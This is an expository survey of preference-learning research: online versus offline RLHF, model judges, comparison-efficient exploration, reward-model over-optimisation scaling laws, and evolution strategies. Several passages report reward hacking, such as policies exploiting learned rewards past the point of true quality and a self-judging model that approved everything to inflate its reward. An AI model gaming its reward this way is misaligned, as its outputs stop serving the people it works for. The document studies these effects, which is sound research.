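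This experiment compares two ways of learning from preferences. The gap between them measures how much more a model can learn from a fixed set of comparisons when it also has a learned reward. It doesn't show whether comparisons are better than demonstrations, because both versions started from the same demonstrations.

Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations:

- Extra training doesn't explain the gap, because the online version still won when both took the same number of steps.
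- The KL penalty was the same in both versions. Song and colleagues had traced the weakness of offline training to poor control of KL divergence, but the penalty they added to DPO did not close the whole gap.
- The new pairs might have made the optimisation easier even though they carried no new information. However, nearly tripling the number of prompts in the online version barely improved it.
- A reward model might make better use of varied data. To test this, the researchers built a narrower dataset from one policy's summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. A round of online training still improved a policy that had already had offline training.

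The separate reward model was more accurate than the reward implied by a DPO policy, although both had learned from the same data. It predicted held-out comparisons better and chose better summaries from large sets of samples. This suggests that the advantage comes from the reward model's accuracy, but it doesn't explain why the same comparisons produce a more accurate reward model than policy.

### Judging may be easier to learn than producing

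Swamy and colleagues argue that a good reward can be a simpler function than the policy that maximises it. In a maze, for example, a judge only needs to check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy needs to know the right direction at every junction. A few human comparisons of complete routes could be enough to learn the judge's rule, but learning every turn directly would take far more examples.

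A large network can represent both functions, so this difference doesn't appear in the equivalence theorem, which assumes that the learner searches all rewards and policies with equal ease. In practice, neural networks seem to learn simple functions from less data than complex ones. A reward model can therefore find a simple rule that fits the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then uses computation to find a policy that follows it. This limits the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO has to search among all policies, including many that fit the comparisons but aren't optimal for any simple reward.

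Researchers call this difference in difficulty the generation–verification gap. If it explains the advantage of online training, the advantage should disappear on tasks where judging an output is as hard as producing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this prediction on two such tasks.

One task was to summarise each post in two words. The policy makes only a few choices in a summary this short, so writing one should be little harder than judging one. On this task, online training improved the win rate by only about one point over offline training.

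The other replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a particular human-written summary. A judge needs the human summary to apply this measure, and a writer who had it could copy it. Online training did not improve ROUGE-L scores, but an extra pass of offline training improved them slightly, so the scores had not reached their ceiling.

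Both results match the prediction, but they have other possible explanations. Swamy and colleagues sampled at a very low temperature, so 25 two-word summaries of the same post may include many duplicates, leaving little difference between the best and the worst. With ROUGE-L, the reward model had to score summaries of new posts without seeing the human versions. It may have been inaccurate, and training on an inaccurate reward wouldn't help under any theory. The researchers claim only that they found less evidence against their explanation than against the others.

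There is some more direct evidence that judging summaries is simple. Reward models much smaller than the policy chose summaries about as well as those the same size as the policy, and much larger ones were no better. If this explanation is right, the advantage of online training should also vanish once there are enough comparisons to determine the policy everywhere, though 93,000 were not enough on this task.

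### Measuring the gap on short stories

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, measured the generation–verification gap for fiction. A model writes $N$ stories from the same prompt, compares every pair, and picks the story that wins most often. The gap is the quality of the chosen story minus the average quality of a single attempt. For two stories it equals

$$\text{Gap}=\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\Delta|\,(q-\tfrac12)\,\big]$$

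where $\Delta$ is the difference in quality between the stories and $q$ is the probability that the judge picks the better one. If the stories differ by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the judge is right 70% of the time, letting it choose raises the expected quality by 0.04. The benefit disappears if the stories are all equally good or if the judge does no better than chance. It becomes negative if the judge tends to prefer the worse story.

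A small training step with an idealised optimiser also provably raises average quality in proportion to this gap. This result gives a condition for a model to improve by judging its own work, but it covers only one small step, and the gap can shrink as training continues.

The experiments used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. GPT-5.2 usually rated a story that a Qwen3 model chose from two or more attempts as better than a single attempt. The advantage grew with the number of attempts and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model.

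To exploit the gap, a frozen copy of the 4-billion-parameter model judged pairs of stories, and another copy was trained on its judgments. The judge applied a hand-written list of criteria, with a new criterion added every 100 steps. Training used no human comparisons. Afterwards, three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time on average.

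The method replaces human labels with a large amount of computation. Eight stories form 28 pairs, so judging every pair on 13 criteria takes 364 judgements per prompt. Motwani and colleagues measured the improvement over the starting model and compared their method mainly with other kinds of reinforcement learning. The result shows that self-judgement can improve a model, but not that it works better than copying good stories.

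### What a model judge can show

A win rate measures how often a judge prefers one system's responses to another's, but not how much better they are or whether either set is good. In Motwani and colleagues' experiment, three model judges compared the trained model with the original on the same writing benchmark. The trained model won 69% of comparisons according to GPT-5.2, 65% according to DeepSeek V3.2 and 59% according to Claude 4.5 Opus. Although Claude preferred the trained model's stories in most direct comparisons, it gave them slightly lower marks on average (40.0 against 40.8 out of 100).

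The direction of a difference is therefore more reliable than its size, especially when several judges agree. Human annotators also preferred the trained model, which is stronger evidence than another model judge's preference. But human judgments are imperfect too, since researchers in the Reddit experiment agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

Model judges can also share a bias. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with small edits, then tested whether their reward model preferred the edited versions. When the edit made a summary shorter, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the improved version 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people. If a model judge has a similar preference for length, training can raise the win rate by making responses longer. GPT-4o's judgements of the Reddit summaries could have had this problem, but Swamy and colleagues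 also compared the policies without GPT-4o. They calculated how well each policy fitted the human comparisons, with a KL penalty, and the online version was still better.

Evidence is weaker when one model has several roles. In the two-word experiment, GPT-4o wrote the candidate summaries, chose the winners used for training and judged the final results. A high win rate in this experiment shows that a policy learned GPT-4o's preferences, which may differ from people's.

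### When reinforcement learning beat copying

Direct comparisons with supervised fine-tuning have given mixed results. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from a verifier, which checks whether an answer is correct, and reaches the conclusion in its title. Swamy and colleagues cite its results on visual reasoning as evidence that learned judgement transfers better to unfamiliar inputs. The paper's results support reinforcement learning over copying, but because the verifier checks correctness, they do not show that human comparisons would work as well.

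Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, trained a language model to follow instructions with precise requirements, such as a maximum length or a word to avoid. One language model turned each prompt into a checklist, another judged whether a response met each item, and the reward was the share of items met. In the final test, IFEval, a program checks the requirements, so a response can't score well merely because a model judge would rate it highly.

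The researchers trained Cohere's Command R7B model on rewards from a 20-billion-parameter judge. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on responses from a 120-billion-parameter model, which gave copying the advantage of a stronger teacher. The table shows percentage scores on IFEval and two mathematics tests, and includes a run that used the program's checks as its reward. None of the reinforcement-learning runs trained on mathematics.

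| | IFEval | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.9 | 87.6 | 35.7 |
| Copying the larger model | 81.9 | 83.6 | 31.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, model judge | 84.2 | 89.6 | 39.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, program-checked | 88.9 | 87.8 | 36.8 |

Reinforcement learning with the model judge beat copying by 2.3 points on IFEval. It also avoided the losses in mathematics, which Dash and colleagues think occurred because copying overwrote existing abilities. A policy that learns from its own responses only needs to change what affects the reward, while copying also trains it to imitate the teacher's wording and habits.

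The IFEval advantage depended on the design of the reward. When the 20-billion-parameter judge gave one overall verdict on each response instead of using a checklist, training on those verdicts gave a score of only 80.8, below the score for copying. The demonstrations came from a model, so the result doesn't show how well copying human-written ones would have worked.

The quality of the judge mattered even more. With a frozen copy of the starting model as judge, 200 training steps left the IFEval score unchanged at 73.8. Motwani and colleagues had success with a self-judging model, but their judge compared pairs of stories, while this one answered a yes-or-no question about each requirement. The models and tasks also differed. A model may therefore have a useful generation–verification gap on one task but not on another.

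Letting the judge change during training gave worse results. When the same network produced and judged the responses without safeguards, it could get more reward by approving everything, and its IFEval score fell to 55.1 after 400 steps. Adding training on correctly labelled judgements and a penalty for approving failed responses prevented the collapse and raised the score to 77.0, still well below the results with a separate, larger judge.

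### When demonstrations did nearly all the work

Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found almost no benefit from adding reinforcement learning to copying. They created 1,877 synthetic problems in which a model has to diagnose a failed AI training run from its settings and logs. A program checked each part of the answer and gave partial credit, so the experiment used no learned reward.

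The experiments used a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters and 1,200 training problems with correct answers. The reinforcement-learning method was GRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that samples a group of answers to each problem and rewards those that score above the group's average. The table shows average scores out of 100 on difficult problems and on problems with unfamiliar wording or variations.

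| | Difficult problems | Unfamiliar problems |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.9 | 34.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 32.5 | 37.0 |
| Copying 1,200 answers | 82.8 | 85.5 |
| Copying, then reinforcement learning | 83.0 | 85.8 |

Copying raised the scores by more than 50 points. Subsequent reinforcement learning added 0.22 points, which is within the noise, on difficult problems of the types that Sagtani and Garg had chosen in advance for the main test. It added 0.33 points on unfamiliar problems, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.68.

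The copied model still had about 15 points to gain, but many of its errors were consistent. On 95 of the 160 difficult problems where it fell short of full marks, it received the same score on all three attempts. If every answer in a GRPO group has the same score, none is above average, so the policy learns nothing from that problem. Sagtani and Garg suggest that this explains the small gains, though they haven't tested it directly.

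The demonstrations were also perfect, because the program that generated each problem supplied its answer. Under the theory of learned rewards, no learner can outperform an optimal demonstrator, so reinforcement learning could only correct errors in the copying. It had little opportunity to do so, because training lasted only 60 steps, with 16 problems per step and eight answers per problem, or 7,680 sampled answers in total. The researchers also ran each method with a single random seed. Longer training or a larger model could give a different result.

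This experiment and *Soft-SVeRL* also started with models at very different levels of performance. Command R7B already scored 74% on instruction following, so many of its attempts were good enough for reinforcement learning to build on. The smaller Qwen model scored about 31 on the diagnostic problems, and 60 steps of trial and error barely improved it. A program generated the correct answers in that experiment. For summaries and stories, someone has to write each demonstration, and a person may recognise a better response than they could write.

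## Language-model experiments on saving comparisons and over-optimisation

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues needed 1.8 minutes of human time for each comparison of book summaries. At that rate, collecting 200,000 comparisons for a language model would take 6,000 hours. Researchers have tried to make each comparison more informative by choosing which responses people see. They have also measured how far they can optimise a policy against a learned reward before its responses get worse.

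### Four ways to gather comparisons

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report an unusually large saving. They took a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on demonstrations, and trained it on up to 200,000 prompts about writing, coding, mathematics and other topics. For each prompt, a labeller chose between two responses. The researchers tried four ways of gathering and using these choices:

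- In offline training, the starting model writes all the responses. A reward model learns from every comparison, and only then does the policy train on it.
- In periodic training, the latest policy writes the responses for each new set of 25,600 comparisons. After each set, the researchers retrain the reward model and the policy from their starting points, using all the comparisons so far.
- In online training, both models receive a small update after every 64 comparisons.
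- Information-directed exploration is online training with an added estimate of the reward model's uncertainty, which determines the pairs that the labeller sees.

To measure performance, the labeller compared each trained model with the starting model on 1,000 new prompts.

### Choosing one pair from sixteen responses

In the reward model, a large network turns a prompt and a response into a list of numbers, and a small network turns that list into a reward. For information-directed exploration, Asghari and colleagues added an ensemble of 100 members. Each member adds the outputs of two more small networks to the main reward. One has fixed random weights, so it shifts the member's rewards by arbitrary amounts. The other learns from the comparisons to correct those shifts. The members come to make similar predictions on responses like those already compared, but their predictions differ on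 unfamiliar responses because the random shifts remain. The ensemble adds less than 5% to the number of parameters.

Each update works like this:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts. Sixteen responses form 120 possible pairs.
2. For every pair, each ensemble member predicts the probability that the first response beats the second.
3. The program sends the labeller the pair whose 100 predictions have the highest variance.
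4. The labeller's answers update the main reward model and then each ensemble member.
5. The policy trains on the updated reward model. It uses the pairs just compared, the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses, and responses to another 64 prompts that nobody labels.

If all 100 members give a pair a probability of 50%, the variance is zero. They agree that the responses are equally good, so another answer would change little. If half of them predict 90% and the other half 10%, the average is still 50% but the variance is 0.16, and the answer is evidence about which half is right. Choosing pairs by variance therefore differs from choosing the pairs whose outcome is hardest to predict, and one of the robot experiments failed almost completely when it used the second method.

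For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

### The affirmative nudge

The policy update is a variant of REINFORCE. For a response $y$ paired with $y'$, it multiplies the gradient of $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ by

$$p(y\succ y'\mid x)-\tfrac12+\epsilon$$

where $p$ is the reward model's probability that $y$ wins, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant that Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. A KL penalty also keeps the policy close to a moving average of its own recent versions.

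Each pair enters the update in both orders. If $p=0.6$ and there is no nudge, the better response has a weight of $+0.1$ and the worse one $-0.1$. With an illustrative nudge of $\epsilon=0.02$, the weights become $+0.12$ and $-0.08$, so the update raises the better response more than it lowers the worse one.

Without the nudge, the model's performance improved for a while during online training and then collapsed. Keeping a version from before the collapse or lowering the learning rate helped, but less than the nudge did. A plausible explanation is that making one response less likely doesn't determine which others become more likely, and some of those may be nonsense. The nudge keeps slightly more probability on responses the model already produces. Hou, Du and colleagues (*Does RLHF Scale?*, 2024) had stabilised some of their training runs with a similar asymmetry, multiplying negative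 rewards by a constant below 1.

### What the tenfold saving measures

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, information-directed exploration matched offline training on 200,000. That would cut the 6,000 hours of human work to 600.

The exploration method saved comparisons without sampling more responses overall. By the paper's description, it samples 32 responses per comparison, or 640,000 for 20,000 comparisons. Offline training samples only four per comparison but uses 200,000 comparisons, for a total of 800,000 responses.

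A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback answered all of these comparisons in place of people, and it also judged the final results. The experiment therefore shows how quickly a policy can learn that model's preferences. The reward model was much larger than the policy and sampled its answers from a Bradley–Terry model, so its choices were not trivial to learn, but people may be inconsistent in ways that this simulation doesn't capture. Because the same model judged all four methods, the ratio between their comparison counts is probably more reliable than the win rates.

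The tenfold figure also compares exploration with offline training, the weakest of the four methods. Online training with randomly chosen pairs already did much better than offline training, so only part of the saving comes from the ensemble. Online training's success also depended on having a reward model. When Asghari and colleagues updated a policy directly from online comparisons, their best result was only somewhat better than offline training. They developed all four methods by trial and error and deliberately left out some of the details needed to reproduce them.

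### The projected thousandfold saving

Asghari and colleagues also project that exploration with a million comparisons would match offline training on a billion. Nobody has run either experiment. To make the projection, they fitted a curve to the win rates of each method,

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\Big(\frac na\Big)^{-b}$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Setting the two curves equal shows that the number of offline comparisons needed grows as a power of the number of online ones. Going from 20,000 against 200,000 to a million against a billion requires a power of about 2.2, so each doubling of the online comparisons has to be worth four to five times as many offline ones.

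The thousandfold saving is a guess based on the measured tenfold saving. The projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest number of comparisons tested, and it depends on both win rates continuing to approach 100% at the fitted pace.

### Smaller savings from other methods

According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier exploration methods reduced the number of comparisons needed by a factor of two to five, on a much narrower range of prompts. Most of these methods try to improve on ordinary online sampling, which *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes as passive because it relies on the policy's own randomness to produce useful pairs.

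Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, present a method called DEPO that keeps a record of what the comparisons have covered. It represents each response by 512 numbers taken from inside a language model, and each pair by the difference $\psi$ between its two responses. After comparisons $\psi_1,\dots,\psi_t$, the uncertainty about a new pair is proportional to

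$$\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1}\psi},\qquad V=\lambda I+\sum_{s=1}^{t}\psi_s\psi_s^\top$$

With $\lambda=1$, the uncertainty of a difference of length 1 is 1 if no comparison has covered its direction, and 0.1 after 99 comparisons in exactly that direction. DEPO adds this term to the DPO objective as a bonus, so training moves the policy away more slowly from kinds of response that few comparisons have tested.

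The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, using a reward model to label the comparisons. POPO and XPO are earlier exploration methods, and POPO comes from Chen and colleagues' work on SE-POPO. The first two columns of results are win rates over the starting model. The last column is the share of medium-difficulty programming problems that a separate coding model solved after training on comparisons decided by test cases.

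| Method | Prompts like those in training | General prompts | Medium coding problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated DPO | 72.5% | 91.2% | 14.5% |
| XPO | 72.9% | 91.6% | 15.2% |
| POPO | 73.2% | 92.4% | 15.0% |
| DEPO | 74.1% | 92.8% | 18.8% |

With the same number of comparisons, DEPO leads POPO by less than one percentage point on both kinds of prompt. By rough interpolation between its second and third rounds, DEPO would have matched the final result of repeated DPO with about 10% fewer comparisons on prompts like those in training and 16% fewer on general prompts. These savings are far smaller than a tenfold reduction, though the baseline here was already an online method.

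*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no clear benefit from selecting pairs over using random ones. The experiments used online DPO to train four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, on either random pairs or pairs chosen by a rule. The rule picked the prompts on which the policy's responses were most varied, then the pairs with the largest gap in the reward implied by the policy. It did not consistently improve win rate, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long as with random pairs. It sometimes prevented a collapse in general ability, mainly in the weakest model.

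This result doesn't contradict the tenfold saving, because a large reward gap is a poor measure of uncertainty. The policy may rank such a pair wrongly, but it may also rank it correctly with high confidence. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule and used neither an ensemble nor a separate reward model. Their result does show that random pairs from the current policy are a strong baseline, which a new selection method has to beat to save comparisons.

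### More prompts are not more comparisons

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on more than 200,000 prompts with a fixed reward model. The reward kept rising throughout, but scores on mathematics and programming tests improved quickly at first and then barely changed. Asghari and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that earlier methods gained little even from much more preference data, but the disappointing result concerned the prompts used to train the policy.

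Hou and colleagues trained reward models on up to 11,000 mathematics questions with up to 40 solutions each, then used them to pick the best of 4 or 64 attempts at new problems. Accuracy improved with more questions and with more solutions per question. For the same total amount of data, using more questions helped more than using more solutions per question. The training labels showed whether each solution was correct, not which solution people preferred.

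*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that overall performance fell when the researchers raised the share of newly collected prompts in the training data from 10% to 20% or 50%. They attribute the drop to a shortage of good prompts.

Extra comparisons, unlike extra prompts, can correct errors in the learned reward. Larger policies gained less from a fixed reward model. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tests fell from 4.4 points for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9 points for a 200-billion-parameter policy.

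### The limit on search

If a policy is optimised hard enough against a fixed reward model, its true quality eventually falls, as it did when Ibarz and colleagues trained new Atari agents on frozen reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models. A reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human labeller and defined the true score. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then maximised each learned reward both by policy-gradient reinforcement learning and by best-of-$n$ sampling, which samples $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, without training the policy.

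One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, a small reward model scored a sponge highest. Among 100, it scored a description of a tornado highest. The tornado response had a much higher learned reward than the sponge response but a lower true score. Results for single prompts are erratic, but averages across prompts follow a smooth curve.

Gao and colleagues described that curve in terms of $d=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. With the starting policy's score set to zero, the average true scores are approximately

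$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants with different values for the two methods. Broadly, $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ the later damage. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

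### Where to stop

The best stopping point $d^*$ is where the slope of the curve reaches zero.

For best-of-$n$, the slope is $\alpha-2\beta d$, so

$$d^*=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad R_{\text{bon}}(d^*)=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta$, so

$$d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*)=\beta d^*$$

Illustrative values are $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$ for best-of-$n$, and $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.15$ for reinforcement learning, with the true score measured in standard deviations.

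| Method | KL divergence | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| Best of 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| Best of 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 (peak) |
| Best of 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |
| Reinforcement learning | 25 | 1.29 |
| Reinforcement learning | 106 | 1.55 (peak) |
| Reinforcement learning | 400 | 1.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 786 | 0 |

The best of 100 responses already achieves 94% of the best-of-$n$ peak, and sampling 60,000 gives a slightly worse result than sampling 100 for 600 times the work. In this example, reinforcement learning peaks at a KL divergence about 17 times larger. Gao and colleagues likewise found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ and reached a higher peak, so a KL limit that is safe for one method can't be assumed to suit the other.

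In a real project, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are unknown, and finding the peak also takes comparisons. Asghari and colleagues saved a version of their offline policy every 160 updates and kept the one the labeller preferred on 1,000 test prompts. A full run of 200,000 comparisons produces about 20 versions, so choosing between them takes about 20,000 extra judgements, as many as the exploration method needed for training.

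### Why the true score falls

Random errors in a learned reward reduce the gain from optimising it but can't turn that gain into a loss. Suppose the learned reward equals the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. A response whose learned reward is two points above average then has an expected true score one point above average. Stronger optimisation always raises the expected true score, by half as much as it raises the learned reward.

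Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the comparisons. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where length helps. The endless Pong rallies may have had a similar cause.

A KL penalty did not prevent over-optimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiments. It slowed the policy's movement away from its starting point, but the true score at any given KL divergence was no higher than without the penalty, so the effect was like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Methods like DPO, which don't use a separate reward model, also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods'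 win rates, and that correcting for length did not prevent the decline.

### What moves the stopping point

Larger reward models allow more search. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ for every size of reward model, while $\beta$ fell steadily as the models grew. The stopping point is very sensitive to $\beta$. In the example above, lowering $\beta$ by 10%, from 0.15 to 0.135, moves the best KL divergence from 106 to 223 and raises the peak from 1.55 to 2.02. For best-of-$n$, a 10% reduction in $\beta$ moves the best $n$ from 1,400 to about 6,100 but raises the peak by only 11%. Policy size mattered less, since a 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

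More comparisons also raised the peak, though Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how the number of comparisons affects $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training once on 8,000 comparisons helped, but training four times on the same 2,000 didn't.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply a formula for the number of comparisons. They treat the true rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $m$ such draws is typically about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average, which leads to two limits:

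- $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, so they can't identify one that is much more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2M)}$ above average.
- A KL budget of $K$ is roughly enough to pick the best of $e^K$ responses, so the gain is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The smaller limit applies. Aouad and colleagues also allow for the fact that only a fraction $p$ of all responses suit a given prompt, which gives

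$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

A well-chosen set of comparisons can provably come within a constant factor of this bound. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If $p=1$, the budget should be around 10.6 for 20,000 comparisons and 12.9 for 200,000.

In a test of the formula, a 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled the comparisons, and smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 of them. The best true score grew almost exactly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 99% of its variation for the smallest reward model. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$ fitted much worse. Plain $\log M$ fitted the smallest model's scores almost equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

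Because the limit grows so slowly, a method that is only slightly better at every budget can save nine tenths of the comparisons. At $p=1$, ten times as many comparisons raise the limit by 10%, from 4.6 to 5.1 standard deviations. Going from a million comparisons to a billion raises it by 21%. The formula assumes that nobody uses the rewards to choose the pairs, so it applies to offline data and doesn't limit what exploration can achieve.

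### Fresh comparisons and their limits

Collecting comparisons of the policy's latest responses should correct the reward model on the kinds of responses the policy now produces. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that if a policy covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, its true score will be $\beta d\log k$ higher than with a single stage. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same across stages and that the distances add up. Going from one stage to two adds $0.69\beta d$, but going from three to four adds only $0.29\beta d$.

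Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. A 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled 1,000 comparisons per round. In the first round, the true score dropped below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence. The improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and nothing the researchers tried eliminated over-optimisation entirely.

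Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, partly because it provided 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. But a reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 also prevented the collapse, so the source of the comparisons matters as well as their number. Restarting the policy from the supervised model in every round also helped. Policies that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover, even with a better reward model.

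New comparisons can fail to correct an error if the reward model is too simple to represent the true preferences. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse a loop in which the policy exploits an error, the policy's outputs become the next training data, and retraining reinforces the error. Standard training ignores how the policy's responses affect the next reward model. Gauthier and colleagues add a penalty that accounts for this effect, and report that it prevented the collapse in small simulations and with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead makes small updates to the reward model during policy training, using information from the policy.

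Asghari and colleagues' experiments also suggest that fresh comparisons alone do not prevent performance from collapsing. Their online method updated the reward model after every 64 comparisons, but its performance still collapsed without the affirmative nudge. Unstable training may have caused this, rather than errors in the reward.

### Ensembles as a brake

An ensemble can also limit over-optimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trains several reward models and uses their average score, their lowest score, or their average minus a penalty for disagreement. If three models score a bad response 1, 1 and 10, the average is 4, so the one faulty model can still raise the policy's reward, whereas the lowest score is 1.

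This is the reverse of exploration, which favours responses on which the models disagree. The two can be combined by collecting human judgements on uncertain responses and training the policy to avoid those responses until the judgements are available. Asghari and colleagues used their ensemble only to choose comparisons and trained the policy on the main reward.

The evidence for ensembles of reward models from successive rounds is mixed. In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, averaging the scores of 70-million-parameter models was no better than using the latest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, taking the average or the lowest score came close to the results from training one model on the pooled comparisons from all rounds. Pooling is simpler when storage and retraining are practical, because it needs only one reward model during policy training.

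### Errors in the labels

None of these remedies can correct for a labeller who prefers the wrong responses. In the scaling-law experiments, the labelling model defines the true score, so its labels are always right. Gao and colleagues note that the experiments therefore leave out a second kind of over-optimisation, caused by differences between the labels and what people want.

Oh and colleagues saw a similar effect when they used a small, weak reward model as the labeller and measured general ability separately. Some policies won more than 90% of the labeller's comparisons, but their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by over 10 percentage points. They collected comparisons online throughout, and collecting more would only have trained the policies further towards the labeller's mistakes.

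## Experiments on evolution strategies and policy gradients

Better comparisons improve a learned reward, but an optimiser still has to maximise it. In most of the experiments so far, the optimiser varied an agent's actions or a model's responses. Evolution strategies vary the network's parameters instead, which in theory suits long tasks and small networks. Researchers have compared them with policy gradients on simulated robots, Atari games and language models, nearly always with a reward that a program can calculate.

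### Robots and Atari games

Salimans and colleagues compared their evolution strategy with TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. They trained the same small network with both methods on six simulated tasks and gave TRPO 5 million steps on each. The table shows the ratio of evolution strategy steps to TRPO steps needed to reach a given share of TRPO's progress.

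| Share of TRPO's progress | Walker2d | Hopper | Inverted double pendulum | Inverted pendulum | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 5.69 | 3.64 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| 75% | 8.02 | 6.05 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 7.88 | 6.94 | 1.23 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.30 |

By the end, the evolution strategy had used less data than TRPO on three tasks, slightly more on one, and seven to eight times as much on Hopper and Walker2d. On Walker2d, it used 38 million steps, while TRPO used 4.8 million.

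Early in training, the evolution strategy was ahead of TRPO on every task. On Hopper and Walker2d, this may be because the robot earns about a point per step for staying upright. A quarter of TRPO's final Walker2d score is 958 points, close to what a robot would earn by standing still for a full 1,000-step episode. If that is the reason, the evolution strategy learned to stand quickly but was slow to learn a good gait.

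The Atari runs held computation roughly equal instead, training the evolution strategy on a billion frames per game and A3C on 320 million. The evolution strategy scored higher on 23 games and lower on 28, but the results varied widely by game. It scored 11,200 on Kangaroo, compared with 106 for A3C, but only 9.5 on Breakout and 148 on Q\*bert, where A3C scored 552 and 13,752.

These results depended on the design of the network. With a standard Atari network, random noise in the parameters often produced a policy that pressed the same button whatever was on the screen, which left no useful differences to select between. Salimans and colleagues fixed this with virtual batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using statistics from a fixed batch of inputs. This makes the untrained policy more sensitive to small changes in the image. For Hopper and Swimmer, they rounded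 each action to one of ten values for a similar reason.

Another experiment tested the claim that the length of an episode doesn't matter to an evolution strategy. In Pong, the agent chose an action on every frame, or on every second, third or fourth frame. Choosing on every frame gives an episode four times as many decisions as choosing on every fourth. All four versions learned at about the same speed, in around 100 updates. This fits the claim, though it is only one game.

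### Walking in ten minutes

A policy-gradient method running on many processors has to send whole gradients between them. In Salimans and colleagues' method, the processors share their random seeds, so each can recreate the noise that the others used. Each processor then only has to send one number per episode, the total reward.

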